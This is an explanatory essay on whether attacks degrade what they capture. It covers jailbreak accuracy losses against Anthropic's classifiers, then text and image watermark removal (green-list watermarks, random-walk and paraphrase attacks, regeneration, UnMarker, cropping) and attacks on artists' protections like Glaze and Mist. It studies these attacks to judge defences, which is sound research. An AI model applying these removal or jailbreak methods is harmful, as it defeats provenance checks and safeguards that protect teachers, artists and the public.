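Zhu and colleagues studied one developer's models and assumed that losses on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful ones. Multiple-choice questions also make losses look smaller, because a model that understands nothing can still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B normally scores 79.2% on the biosecurity questions, so an attack that completely destroyed its knowledge would show a tax of about 68% rather than 100%. In some of the ten ways of asking, the model also received the answer options in plain language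 after reasoning about a disguised question, but someone asking for a dangerous procedure would have no such list to give it.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on another developer's models or on those Anthropic has released since, such as Claude Fable 5. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold elsewhere and call for others to check. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's account of the tests that put a price on universal jailbreaks, is the broadest recent comparison between companies, but it doesn't report how much worse the jailbroken answers are. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the test on agents, because Zhu and colleagues ran it on a version of the model that Anthropic doesn't sell.

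### Choosing which loss to report

The percentage of accuracy lost to jailbreaking can grow even when the jailbroken model becomes more accurate. On CloningScenarios, the jailbroken accuracy of Opus 4.6 rose from 62.7% with ordinary settings to 73.2% at maximum thinking. Its normal accuracy rose proportionally more, from 75.8% to 97.0%, so the relative loss grew from 17% to 25%. Developers should therefore publish the normal and jailbroken scores as well as the percentage loss.

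An average over all 28 jailbreaks includes attacks that Anthropic's classifiers nearly always stop. The smallest loss of accuracy among attacks that get through is more useful, but it can change when a company improves its defences. If Anthropic blocked the strongest attack, attackers could switch to the next strongest in the set, which got past the classifier 84% of the time on two of the models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. Some of the complex ciphers got through more than half the time but reduced accuracy by about a third. By blocking the attacks that reduce accuracy least, a company can push attackers towards ones that reduce it more, at least until somebody finds another attack with a small loss.

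Testers must also decide whether to count refusals. Nikolić and colleagues leave them out, while Zhu and colleagues divide the correct answers by all the questions. In the earlier arithmetic example, the jailbroken model got 376 of 1,000 problems right, so counting refusals would raise the loss from 50% to 60%. In *AgentHarm*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score falls from 81.9% to 68.7% when refused tasks count as failures. The higher score is more relevant to an attacker who can easily try again after a refusal, and the lower one to an attacker who gets a single chance. In a version of the test with more randomness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall score rose from 65.1% to 79.7% when only the best of five attempts at each task counted.

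That gain depends on the attacker recognising the best attempt. Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks gives a jailbreak a lower score for capability gain if only some of its outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out. By that reasoning, the same drop in accuracy protects better against novices than against experts, so a measured loss applies only to the kind of attacker the threat model describes.

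In their advice on safety cases, Zhu and colleagues say that developers should not lower their estimates of the risk from a jailbroken model unless they have tested the particular combination of model, jailbreak and task. A company could still cite a large loss in performance on a long biology task, for example, but it would need to measure that loss again for each new model and each new jailbreak that gets through.

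## Checking whether an attacker can judge quality: text watermarks

An attacker who can tell good results from bad ones can try many times and keep only the good ones, so even an attack that usually spoils the asset may be worth trying. Researchers have studied this most closely for watermarked text. For example, a student who edits an essay to remove its watermark can undo the edits that make it worse and keep the rest, provided the student can tell which ones those are.

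### How a green-list watermark works

Many text watermarks are variants of one that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, known as KGW. It works on *tokens*, as the words and word fragments in a model's vocabulary are called, and changes the scores from which the model computes their probabilities. In the form that Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, describe, the program repeats three steps for every token:

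1. It uses a secret key and the preceding token or tokens to sort the whole vocabulary, seemingly at random, into a green list and a red list. A fraction γ of the vocabulary is green.
2. It adds a bonus δ to the score of every green token, which multiplies that token's odds against any red one by e^δ.
3. It picks the next token using the new scores.

If green and red tokens started out equally likely, a bonus of 2 would raise the chance of a green one from 50% to about 88%. The share of green tokens in a finished text is lower, because at many points only one token fits and the bonus changes nothing.

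Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. If g of the n tokens are green, the detector computes how far that is above the expected number, measured in standard deviations:

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text has 200 tokens. Someone who doesn't know the key would use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 140 green tokens is about 5.7 standard deviations above that average (z = 5.7), which would happen by chance in about one unmarked text in 130 million. If editing brings the count down to 110, z falls to about 1.4, a score that about one unmarked text in eleven would reach. A detector with the common threshold of 4 would not flag the edited text.

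The student has to edit without seeing the colours. A replacement token has an even chance of being green, so getting from 140 green tokens to 110 means redrawing about three quarters of the colours. If the lists depend only on the preceding token, changing one token also redraws the colour of the next, so changing three tokens in every eight, spread evenly, would be enough. Longer texts are harder to clean because, for the same share of green, z grows with the square root of the length. At 800 tokens, a 70% share gives a z of about 11.3. Cox and colleagues reasoned in much the same way about pictures in the 1990s.

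The bonus also makes the model's output worse for ordinary users. With the default settings of Luan and colleagues' green-list scheme, a small model's score fell from 81.1% to 78.0% on school arithmetic and from 54.9% to 50.0% on short programming tasks. Most removal tests compare the edited text with the watermarked text, so they don't include this drop in the attacker's loss of quality.

### Strong and weak watermarks

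Anyone who makes a degradation argument about watermarked text claims that the watermark is *strong* as Zhang and colleagues define it, meaning that erasing it must significantly reduce the text's quality. A *weak* watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to no more than a tenth of the words. At minimum, the detector must flag text copied and pasted unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues define quality with a function Q(x, y), which grades a response y to a prompt x between 0 and 1. An attack succeeds if the detector no longer flags the text and its grade is at least as high as before, even if its meaning has changed.

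### The impossibility theorem

Zhang and colleagues proved that a strong watermark is impossible if attackers have a *quality oracle* and a *perturbation oracle*. A quality oracle is any means of telling whether an altered output is still good. A perturbation oracle makes a random change, such as refilling a gap of a few words, and has at least a small fixed chance of not lowering the quality. The attacker doesn't need the secret key, the detector, or knowledge of which watermark the text carries.

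The attacker starts with the watermarked text and makes a random change. If the text is still at least as good as the original, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise discards it. Repeating this produces a random walk over the good responses to the prompt.

The proof assumes that the walk can get from any good response to any other without passing through bad ones, and that it doesn't settle into a fixed cycle. After enough steps, the walk's position then no longer depends on where it began, a property called mixing. Since the attacker never used the key, the final text is effectively a good response picked without knowledge of the key. The detector must rarely flag such texts, or it would also flag essays that people wrote themselves. If it wrongly flags a fraction ε of unmarked texts, the attacker's text goes undetected with a probability close to 1 − ε. A more sensitive detector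 wouldn't help the defender, because it would also flag more unmarked texts.

The main version of the theorem guarantees only about half that success rate, because it assumes mixing only among texts of at least median quality, and a watermarked text may start below the median. With ε at 10%, the guaranteed rate is about 45%. The number of attempts is proportional to the mixing time and inversely proportional to the chance that a change preserves quality.

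Some prompts have only one good answer, such as a set of equations whose solution must appear in a fixed format. The walk then has no other good answer to move to. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, nobody could watermark such an answer, because a watermark works by choosing among many good answers.

The theorem doesn't establish how long mixing takes for real essays, or whether real attackers have a good enough judge. In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) proved a limit that holds even if the attacker has no judge. It applies to schemes that hide a string of symbols, each taken from q possibilities. If the attacker can change more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols, no detector can both avoid false alarms and reliably detect the tampering. With two possible symbols, the limit is half. Rewording a whole text without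 knowing the colours leaves each colour to chance, so in a half-green scheme about half of them change, which is roughly the limit. The result doesn't cover quality, and Francati and colleagues think that removing a watermark from text usually takes extensive edits that alter the content, whereas cropping and resizing can be enough to remove one from a picture.

### The first tests, on Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on 200-token continuations of news stories, which Llama 2 7B generated with one of three watermarks. A much weaker model made the changes. The main check on quality was a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. The average z fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for KGW, and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram, a variant that keeps the same green list throughout the text.

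GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, then compared the edited texts with the originals. Each comparison scored +1 if it strongly preferred the edited text, −1 if it strongly preferred the original, and 0 otherwise. The average for KGW was −0.09, which means GPT-4 strongly preferred the original in about nine more comparisons per 100 than it strongly preferred the edited text. Slight preferences count as zero, so the scale doesn't measure small losses in quality. The average also covers only successful attacks, and an attacker who can't run the detector doesn't know which attacks succeeded.

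Zhang and colleagues also had the weak model write 40 continuations by itself, and GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama 2's version every time. The weak model therefore couldn't have produced text of that quality alone. The attack relied on starting from a good text and throwing away the bad edits.

Edelman, Zhang and Barak expect better models to help attackers more than defenders. Better models can make more convincing changes and should be better judges of quality, assuming that checking a piece of writing is easier than producing it, but greater capability doesn't make watermarks easier to embed. The watermarked model can itself act as the judge. In *Watermarking in the Sand* (2023), a summary of their research, they add that a judge only has to answer yes or no, which leaves no room for a watermark.

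Suppose someone asks a model for an essay that also meets an arbitrary mathematical condition, so strict that only one good essay satisfies it. No model could do this in 2023, but one that could would have no freedom in its choice of words and so could not embed a watermark.

### Slow mixing and unreliable judges

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the two assumptions on texts by Llama 3.1 70B, a larger and newer model. To test mixing, they took two responses to the same prompt, edited one of them many times, and asked a language model which response the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the model would have been right about half the time. It was right in all but 53 of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models correctly settled the rest. The edited texts could still be traced to their originals after 1,000 single-word changes or 100 rewrites of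 the whole document. One method of rewriting took 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for 100 steps.

This is strong evidence that such walks don't mix in any practical amount of time, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them. But a text can lose its watermark and still be traceable. An essay might keep its argument and examples but lose its excess of green words. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a paper on another watermark, measured similarity on a scale from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. Paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13. The paraphrases were clearly traceable, but the detector caught only 34.9% of them for one marked model and 57.0% for another.

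Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that a path of good texts always connects two good responses to a prompt. If one response were *Star Wars* and the other *The Lord of the Rings*, the stories halfway between would probably be a muddle. The proof relies on such paths, though a real attacker only has to reach some unmarked text nearby.

A test of the quality oracle compared the verdicts of automatic judges with human verdicts on 795 edited texts. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o with extra training on human verdicts, reached an F1 score of 77.4%, where 100% would mean complete agreement with people. It was too expensive for a long attack, and the judge used in the attacks scored 69.8%. Over hundreds of edits, a judge like this approves many harmful changes, and the damage builds up.

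They then ran full attacks with seven editing methods against KGW and two watermarks that take the text's meaning into account, SIR and Adaptive. On average, the attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time. Human reviewers judged only about 40% of the cleaned texts they read to be at least as good as the originals, which reduced the success rate to 10.5%.

Attackers would choose the best editing method for each watermark, though, rather than one at random. Even then, the success rate after human review was below half, at about 49% for SIR, 23% for KGW and 18% for Adaptive. These estimates are rough, because ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and method. Any preference for the original also counted as damage, even though a student may accept a slightly worse essay, and some reviewers may have preferred one of two equally good texts by chance.

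Both teams attacked KGW by removing short stretches of text and filling in the gaps. Zhang and colleagues brought the average detection score below the usual threshold for statistical significance, while Harel-Canada and colleagues removed the watermark in only 32% of cases, or 23% after human review. The second team started with text from a better model, used human reviewers and counted failed attacks when calculating its success rate, so its results are more relevant to an attacker who wants to keep the quality of a good model's prose.

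### Judges in 2026

Newer models still often disagree with people about writing. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, asked several models which of two pieces of creative writing people had preferred. The models were right about 51% to 64% of the time, and GPT-5.2 scored between 53% and 57%. In a study of only 30 pairs, *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) found that an AI judge agreed with people on 63% of comparisons about following instructions but only 40% of those about writing quality.

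In a random-walk attack, the judge mainly has to notice when an edit makes the text worse. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on edits that should change their verdict and edits that should not. The judges correctly kept their verdict for 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it for only 31.9% of the relevant ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict for 56.1% of the relevant edits. It is a small model, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

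Strong models have biases as well. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol preferred AI-written sections of academic papers to those by human experts in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. An attacker using such a judge could produce an essay that another AI would like but a teacher wouldn't. The preference reversed when the researchers adjusted the marking criteria using good human writing, so an attacker with examples of what the reader values might get a much better judge.

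*Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that a universal quality oracle for computer programs is impossible, because no general method can check whether a given program does what its prompt asked. This is a fair objection to the theorem in its most general form, but an attacker usually cares about one program and can run it on some test cases.

The 2026 results support Harel-Canada and colleagues on automatic judges of open-ended writing. They matter less to someone removing the watermark from a single essay, who can read it and decide whether it is good enough. An attacker needs an automatic judge only when there are too many edits or texts for a person to check.

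### Paraphrasing

An attacker can skip the random walk, have a language model paraphrase the whole text once, and read the result. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues thought this had only mixed success, because paraphrases often left some phrases intact or made the writing worse.

Luan and colleagues tested their own watermark and five others against two paraphrasers, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Luna. None of the six was reliably detectable afterwards. The detector for their own watermark, set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, caught fewer than 10% of the paraphrases by either model. For most of the schemes, the paraphrases scored about 0.89 for similarity of meaning to the original, where 1 is identical, and were only slightly longer. GPT-3.5 Turbo removed the watermarks about as well as GPT-5.6 Luna. The newer model might have written better prose, but Luan and colleagues didn't have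 people compare the results.

In SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its own products, the model draws several candidate tokens and a secret scoring rule picks one in a kind of tournament. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested an open-source version alongside KGW and Unigram. They used a small paraphraser with 1.5 billion parameters and discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning too much. The paraphraser removed all the KGW and Unigram watermarks that the detectors had found, and 58 of the 59 from SynthID-Text.

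Those watermarks were hard to detect even before any attack. The detectors missed 70% of the KGW texts, 83% of the Unigram texts and 80% of the SynthID-Text ones, out of only 30 texts each. The test therefore shows little about a watermark that works well on unedited text. Tamim and Khan also cite WaterPark, a larger comparison from 2025, in which the detection rate for SynthID-Text was 99.8% on unedited text and 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. A single rewrite by ChatGPT brought the detection rate for every watermark in that comparison below 30%.

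*Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports much lower removal rates. The best paraphraser succeeded 23% of the time against Unigram and 14% against SynthID-Text. But Ng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the score fell below the value expected for unmarked text, a test that many unmarked texts would fail. For Unigram, the best paraphraser reduced the average z-score from 8.4 to 0.9, and none of the 100 paraphrases scored above 3.6, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would have missed them all.

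SynthID-Text did better in the same test. Marked texts scored 0.563 on average and unmarked ones 0.501, and marked texts still scored 0.538 after the same model paraphrased them. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score to 0.510, but raised the average number of grammatical errors per text from about 2 to 24. Paraphrasing almost eliminated such errors. These particular tools either left part of the watermark or spoiled the grammar, which is a fair point for the defender. But some of the damage comes from crude software, as with the blurred pictures of the 1990s. The synonym program chose replacements from a dictionary database, and a modern language model would make far fewer mistakes.

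Some researchers now try to tie the watermark to a text's meaning instead of its wording. *PASA* (2026) introduced one such scheme, which withstood an older paraphraser better than watermarks on individual tokens did. After a program replaced some of the words in one model's texts, PASA's detector still caught 93% of them, compared with 73.5% for KGW. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) describes another scheme, which doesn't lower output quality or require access to the model's internals. To remove such a watermark, an attacker may have to change what the text says. That would be a loss for someone who needs a particular explanation or story, but not for a student who can hand in a different essay. Taking meaning into account also doesn't guarantee a strong watermark. SIR was designed to survive paraphrasing, but Harel-Canada and colleagues found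 it the easiest to remove of the three watermarks they tested.

### Writing the text afresh

A student who has an unmarked model as good as the marked one doesn't need to remove the watermark, because they can give the unmarked model the same prompt and get an essay without one. For this reason, Harel-Canada and colleagues say a removal attack counts as a success only if the attacker's tools are significantly weaker than the marked model.

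The student's best alternative is then to use the unmarked model, which makes attacking the watermark pointless even if removing it would do no damage. The company can correctly say that its watermark isn't worth attacking, but the teacher still receives an AI-written essay that no detector will flag.

Luan and colleagues tested paraphrasing by watermarking text from a model with 3 billion parameters and having the far more capable GPT-5.6 Luna rewrite it. Anyone who can use GPT-5.6 Luna could have asked it for the essay directly, so this test can't support or refute a degradation argument. For that, testers need to watermark the writing of an excellent model and have a clearly worse one try to remove the watermark.

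Harel-Canada and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite texts from a 70-billion-parameter model, one sentence at a time. This removed the watermark in 19% to 75% of cases, depending on the scheme. Reviewers compared 60 of the texts that had lost their watermark with the originals and judged 28 to be at least as good. This is the closest experiment to a test on text written by a leading 2026 model, which nobody appears to have published.

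The argument is therefore most plausible when the marked model writes noticeably better than any unmarked one and the attacker needs that better prose. If the attacker mainly wants the model's ideas or analysis, a weaker model may reword them without losing much. As unmarked models improve, fewer attackers will have a reason to start from marked text.

### What weak watermarks are still good for

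Many people who use AI-written text never try to hide it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could use weak watermarks to keep AI-written text out of the training data for new models. Such watermarks also make cheating and misinformation a little more expensive or inconvenient. A teacher would catch students who paste in an essay unchanged, though not those who paraphrase it first.

Luan and colleagues designed their system for organisations that want to check their own reports or code for AI-written passages. The organisation already holds the documents, often in nearly their original form, and staff may have no reason to disguise them. The system lets the organisation check them without showing the text to the company that holds the key.

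A watermark can also carry an identifier. In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) hid 24 bits, enough to distinguish nearly 17 million users, in texts of 127 to 200 tokens, about the length of a product review. They recovered the identifier almost every time from unedited 200-token texts. It withstood deletions and light paraphrasing reasonably well, but heavier rewriting remained a problem. A company could use this to trace fake reviews to an account if the people posting them don't rewrite them.

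Watermark evidence is weaker when someone has a reason to dispute it. If the detector finds no watermark, the text may be human-written, paraphrased or the work of an unmarked model. A positive result can also mislead, because a model trained on marked text may inherit traces of the watermark and people can forge one. Luan and colleagues showed that someone without the key who could query the detector about individual tokens could write new text that it flagged as watermarked. The attack worked for all 1,000 texts they tried against their own scheme. Tamim and Khan concluded that none of the three watermark implementations they tested met the standard for scientific evidence in US federal courts.

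## Testing against ordinary AI tools: watermarked and protected images

An ordinary image model can remove a watermark by redrawing the whole picture at once, and the attacker can judge the result by looking at it. Removal doesn't require hundreds of small edits with a quality check on each. The same models also remove many of the protective perturbations that artists add to their work. Anyone who claims that removal spoils a picture therefore has to test the claim against tools that weren't designed as attacks.

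### Damaging a picture and repairing it

Older attacks mostly corrupted the picture, for example by adding random noise, cropping it or compressing it heavily. The watermark and the picture share the same pixels, so an attack strong enough to defeat the detector usually left visible damage. Designers also trained their watermarks to survive common distortions, so milder attacks tended to fail. Attackers could also try to remove the watermark by blurring or filtering the picture, but this rarely worked on the more resilient watermarks.

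Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*. Their *regeneration* attack adds enough noise to destroy the watermark, then uses a generative model to rebuild the picture. Many image models are diffusion models, which developers train by adding noise to many pictures and adjusting the model until it can remove the noise. Given a noisy photograph of a dog, such a model fills in plausible fur because its training pictures contained a lot of fur, but it doesn't restore the watermark because photographs of dogs don't normally contain one.

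The defender's argument relied on the damage to the image being permanent. Once a model could repair that damage, how much image quality the attacker lost depended on how good the repair was.

### How much noise hides a watermark

Zhao and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every possible detector, including ones that nobody has invented yet. If a detector wrongly flags a fraction ε₁ of unmarked pictures, the fraction ε₂ of marked pictures that it misses after the attack satisfies

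ε₂ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁) − LΔ/σ)

Δ is the size of the watermark, measured as the straight-line distance between the marked and unmarked pictures when each is treated as a list of numbers. The attack may first convert the picture into a more compact list, and L is the factor by which this stretches or shrinks the watermark. σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number. Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation.

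Suppose a detector flags 1% of unmarked pictures, and the noise level σ equals LΔ. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Subtracting 1 leaves 1.33, and Φ(1.33) is about 0.91, so the detector must miss at least about 91% of the marked pictures. With half as much noise, it must miss at least 63%. With a fifth as much, it must miss at least 0.4%, which hardly limits it.

The condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because Δ adds up over the whole picture while σ applies to each number separately. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1 and the watermark changes every one by 0.01, Δ is about 8.9. Noise of that size on every pixel would leave almost nothing of the picture to repair, so the guarantee is useful only if the compact list shrinks the watermark a lot. Zhao and colleagues found that the lists computed by neural networks do shrink existing watermarks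 substantially, and that an actual detector did worse after the attack than the theorem requires.

They also prove that if a model can restore a noisy copy of the unmarked picture, it can restore a noisy copy of the marked one with only a slightly higher chance of failure. The watermark therefore adds little to the attacker's loss of quality. Most of that loss comes from the image model's own mistakes, which become smaller as image models improve.

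### Larger watermarks

Zhao and colleagues tested regeneration on four watermarks, using 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated pictures. Regeneration removed three of them more than 99% of the time. It removed the fourth, StegaStamp, only when they used a diffusion model and a lot of noise, which also lowered picture quality.

StegaStamp changes pictures much more than the others do, and by the theorem a larger watermark takes more noise to hide. But it also noticeably blurs the pictures it marks, so ordinary users get worse pictures. In *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), people looked for flaws in pictures marked by several methods and found the most in those marked by StegaStamp.

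Automatic measures of image quality can mislead testers. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one type of regeneration scored better on these measures than the diffusion model did, even though it left pictures blurrier. Gowal and colleagues found little correlation between such measures and human ratings.

A *semantic* watermark alters what the picture shows, so it avoids the theorem's limit on small changes. Tree-Ring, for example, hides a pattern in the random noise a diffusion model starts from. The picture may differ a lot from the one the model would otherwise have made, but it still fits the user's request, and nobody sees the unmarked version. Tree-Ring resisted regeneration well enough that Zhao and colleagues recommended more work on semantic watermarks.

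In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner attacked semantic watermarks differently. They reasoned that a watermark that works on any picture and survives ordinary editing must lie in the strengths of the picture's wave patterns, where Cox and colleagues put theirs in the 1990s. Semantic watermarks mostly use the coarse patterns, and other watermarks mostly use the fine ones. UnMarker disrupts both, using a program that imitates human vision to limit the visible change. Combined with mild cropping, it reduced detection to 43% or less for each of the seven watermarks tested. It needs neither the detector nor a generative model.

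Researchers disagree about how much UnMarker damages a picture. Kassis and Hengartner reported that it preserves quality better than earlier attacks. *DeMark* (2026), which introduces a rival attack, reports a noticeable loss of quality and processing times of up to five minutes per picture. Pleimling and colleagues tested two versions of UnMarker on Tree-Ring without cropping. The version that disrupts only the coarse patterns left the pictures in good condition, but a detector still caught 96% of them. The version that also disrupts the fine patterns scored 63 on an automatic measure of visible distortion, compared with 8 for the first version (lower is better).

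Cropping away a tenth of the picture helped UnMarker far more, reducing detection to 18%. Few people who want to spread a fake photograph would mind losing its edges. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) proposes combining both types of watermark to resist UnMarker.

### General image models as attacks

Pleimling and colleagues asked whether an attacker still needs specialised software. They gave protected pictures to five general image models, four free to download and one commercial, with a short request to clean the picture. They didn't adapt the models to the protections or use knowledge of how the protections worked. Their eight case studies covered six protections, including watermarks and perturbations meant to stop people from editing a face or imitating a style.

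The table shows the percentage of pictures that stayed protected in three of the studies, by the number of parameters in the free model. UnGANable is a perturbation that stops a certain type of AI model from reproducing and altering a face. PRC is a watermark that the image model adds as it generates a picture. SIREN marks an artist's pictures so the artist can later show that somebody trained a model on them.

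| Protection | 0.9 billion | 2 billion | 6.6 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | 36.8 | 22.2 | 36.3 | 23.9 |
| PRC | 87.8 | 26.2 | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| SIREN | 14.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

Pleimling and colleagues concluded that larger and more advanced models remove more of the protection. The smallest model, also an old one, did worst against all three protections, but the other results don't follow size. The 2-billion-parameter model did better on UnGANable than one more than three times as large, probably because of its newer design. The 6.6-billion-parameter model removed every PRC watermark, but it changed the pictures more than the largest model did. An attacker can usually remove more of a protection by letting the model redraw more of the picture, so comparisons of removal rates have to account for image quality.

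The commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, is better evidence that progress helps attackers. Pleimling and colleagues gave it 100 pictures from which the largest free model had failed to remove the PRC watermark. After combining the two models' results, they estimated that the detector would catch 6% of pictures, down from 25.8%. On the face pictures, GPT-4o raised an automatic quality score from 0.54 for the originals to 0.64, so by that measure the attack improved the pictures.

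Some attackers need an exact copy rather than a better-looking picture. GPT-4o's version of a Tree-Ring picture still showed a white tiger wearing a crown, but the picture was slightly different. The difference doesn't matter to someone who needs any convincing image of a tiger in a crown, but a change like this could be a serious problem for, say, someone trying to pass off a stolen photograph as their own.

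GPT-4o was also less effective than UnMarker against Tree-Ring when both attacks included cropping. It left 56% of the watermarks detectable, compared with 18% for UnMarker. General models therefore don't replace specialised attacks in every case, and a defender should test both.

### Designing a protection around the attack

Since the attack is public, a defender could in principle design a perturbation that survives it. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with UnGANable. The program that creates the perturbation improves it in many small steps, so they ran an image model on the picture after each step and had the program correct for what the model had removed. On 17 pictures where the original attack had succeeded, the new perturbation protected only about 17%. The program seemed to get stuck, since its measure of success stopped rising after four steps.

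The researchers' redesign of SIREN also failed. A detector found the redesigned mark in 99% of cases before the attack and in none afterwards. These are only two attempts, by researchers whose main interest was the attack, and the first used a single older image model. A team that specialises in defence might do better.

Pleimling and colleagues had more hope for VINE, a watermark that changes the coarse patterns of a picture, because editing and regeneration mostly rewrite fine detail. The watermark largely survived, and the detector still caught 87.8% of VINE's marks after the best free model had redrawn the pictures.

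They then noticed that VINE changed the picture mostly near its edges. They cropped 0.7% of it, which is a pixel or two from each side of a 512 by 512 picture and too little for anyone to notice, and enlarged the rest to the original size. Detection fell to 6.6%. Someone who had tested VINE only against image models would have missed this attack, which uses no AI, and wrongly concluded that removing the watermark was difficult and costly. In 1998, Petitcolas and colleagues similarly shifted a picture slightly to defeat a watermark that withstood noise.

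The idea behind VINE may still be sound. A watermark that spread its coarse changes over the whole picture would not disappear with the edges, although larger changes to coarse patterns are easier to see.

### Protecting artists' work

Artists use Glaze and Mist to add a perturbation to their pictures before posting them. If someone then trains an image model on the pictures to copy the style, the model is supposed to learn the wrong style or produce distorted images. Nightshade is meant to discourage companies from collecting pictures without permission, by making models trained on them confuse one subject with another. All three add perturbations similar to those used to fool classifiers, but here the perturbation is the defence and removing it is the attack.

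Hönig and colleagues (2025) cleaned protected artworks with little effort, using ordinary tools such as image upscalers, and then asked people to judge imitations made from them. They concluded that Glaze, Mist and a third protection could not reliably stop someone from copying an artist's style. LightShed, a later attack, takes more preparation. Because the protection programs are public, its developers could make pairs of protected and unprotected pictures and train a model to recognise and subtract the perturbation the programs add.

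Pleimling and colleagues compared their attack with earlier attacks on Mist. In one test, they trained an image model on 19 protected Van Gogh paintings and had it produce new pictures in the same style. A classifier ranked Van Gogh in its top three for only 1.3% of the new pictures. This rose to 48.2% when a specialised attack had cleaned the paintings first, and to 74.6% when a free general model had done so. But even after the best attack, the classifier ranked Van Gogh first only 4.1% of the time. These figures don't include the score for a model trained on unprotected paintings, so we can't tell how much of the style the attacker still lost.

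They also ran a user study in which 15 people compared generated pictures of cats. In over 80% of comparisons, participants thought pictures made after cleaning with GPT-4o fitted the description better than pictures made from photographs that had never been protected. With LightShed, participants instead preferred the unprotected version more than 85% of the time. In a second study with six people, GPT-4o also clearly beat the attack Hönig and colleagues had used.

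This is weaker evidence against Mist than it appears. Participants showed no significant preference between pictures made from unprotected photographs and pictures made from protected, uncleaned ones. So the study doesn't show that Mist did any damage for the attacks to repair, though with only about 20 pairs of pictures per comparison, it could easily have missed some. Cat photographs are also a poor test of style imitation. GPT-4o may have made the pictures more attractive and easier to recognise as cats, but someone who wants to imitate a particular painter needs the brushwork to survive.

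The developers of Glaze have never claimed that it is permanent, and they warn on their website that a future algorithm might overcome it and expose art that is already protected. After LightShed appeared, Shawn Shan, who led the research on Glaze and Nightshade, defended such tools as a deterrent. That defense depends on how much effort the attack takes. It is most plausible for companies that collect pictures by the billion and may prefer to skip a protected one. It is less plausible for a person who wants to copy one artist, because that person has only a few pictures to clean and may already be using an image model that can clean them.

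### Google's SynthID

SynthID-Image is the invisible watermark that Google adds to pictures from its own AI models. By the time Gowal and colleagues described it in 2025, Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames. They published results for a version offered to partner companies, tested on 10,000 pictures with 30 everyday edits such as cropping, rotation, compression and photo filters. With the detector set to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, it caught 99.98% of marked ones when the strength of each edit was random, and 99.72% when every edit was at its strongest. For the next best watermark, the figures were 90.6% and 83.4%.

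The tests used only edits that people judged mild enough to leave the picture usable. Within those limits, the results show that ordinary editing won't remove the watermark, so an attacker who relied on it would have to damage the picture badly. They don't show what a determined attacker could do. Gowal and colleagues describe testing against regeneration only with weak models. They accept that perfect security is impossible, and aimed to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as possible. Google is therefore relying on attacks being expensive at least as much as on their reducing the picture's quality.

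UnMarker is the best-documented attack on SynthID. The University of Waterloo press release *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that UnMarker worked more than half the time on pictures from several companies' models, including Google's, and that people could not see the difference. The United Nations University article *UnMarker the AI tool that exposes the fatal flaw in deepfake defense* reports that it reduced detection of SynthID from 100% to about 21%. These tests used an earlier version of the watermark than the one in use in late 2026. Google can also update its detector to recognise pictures that a known attack has altered, but an artist who has already posted a protected picture can't do anything similar.

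In 2026, a software developer claimed to have worked out how SynthID watermarks images, and to be able to remove the watermark and add it to other images. *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, Weatherbed's report for The Verge, judged the claim only partly right, and Google denied it. The developer acknowledged that the method confused the detector but did not delete the watermark. Confusing the detector is enough for someone who only wants the picture to pass as real. But Google's denial and the lack of published test results make this much weaker evidence than UnMarker.

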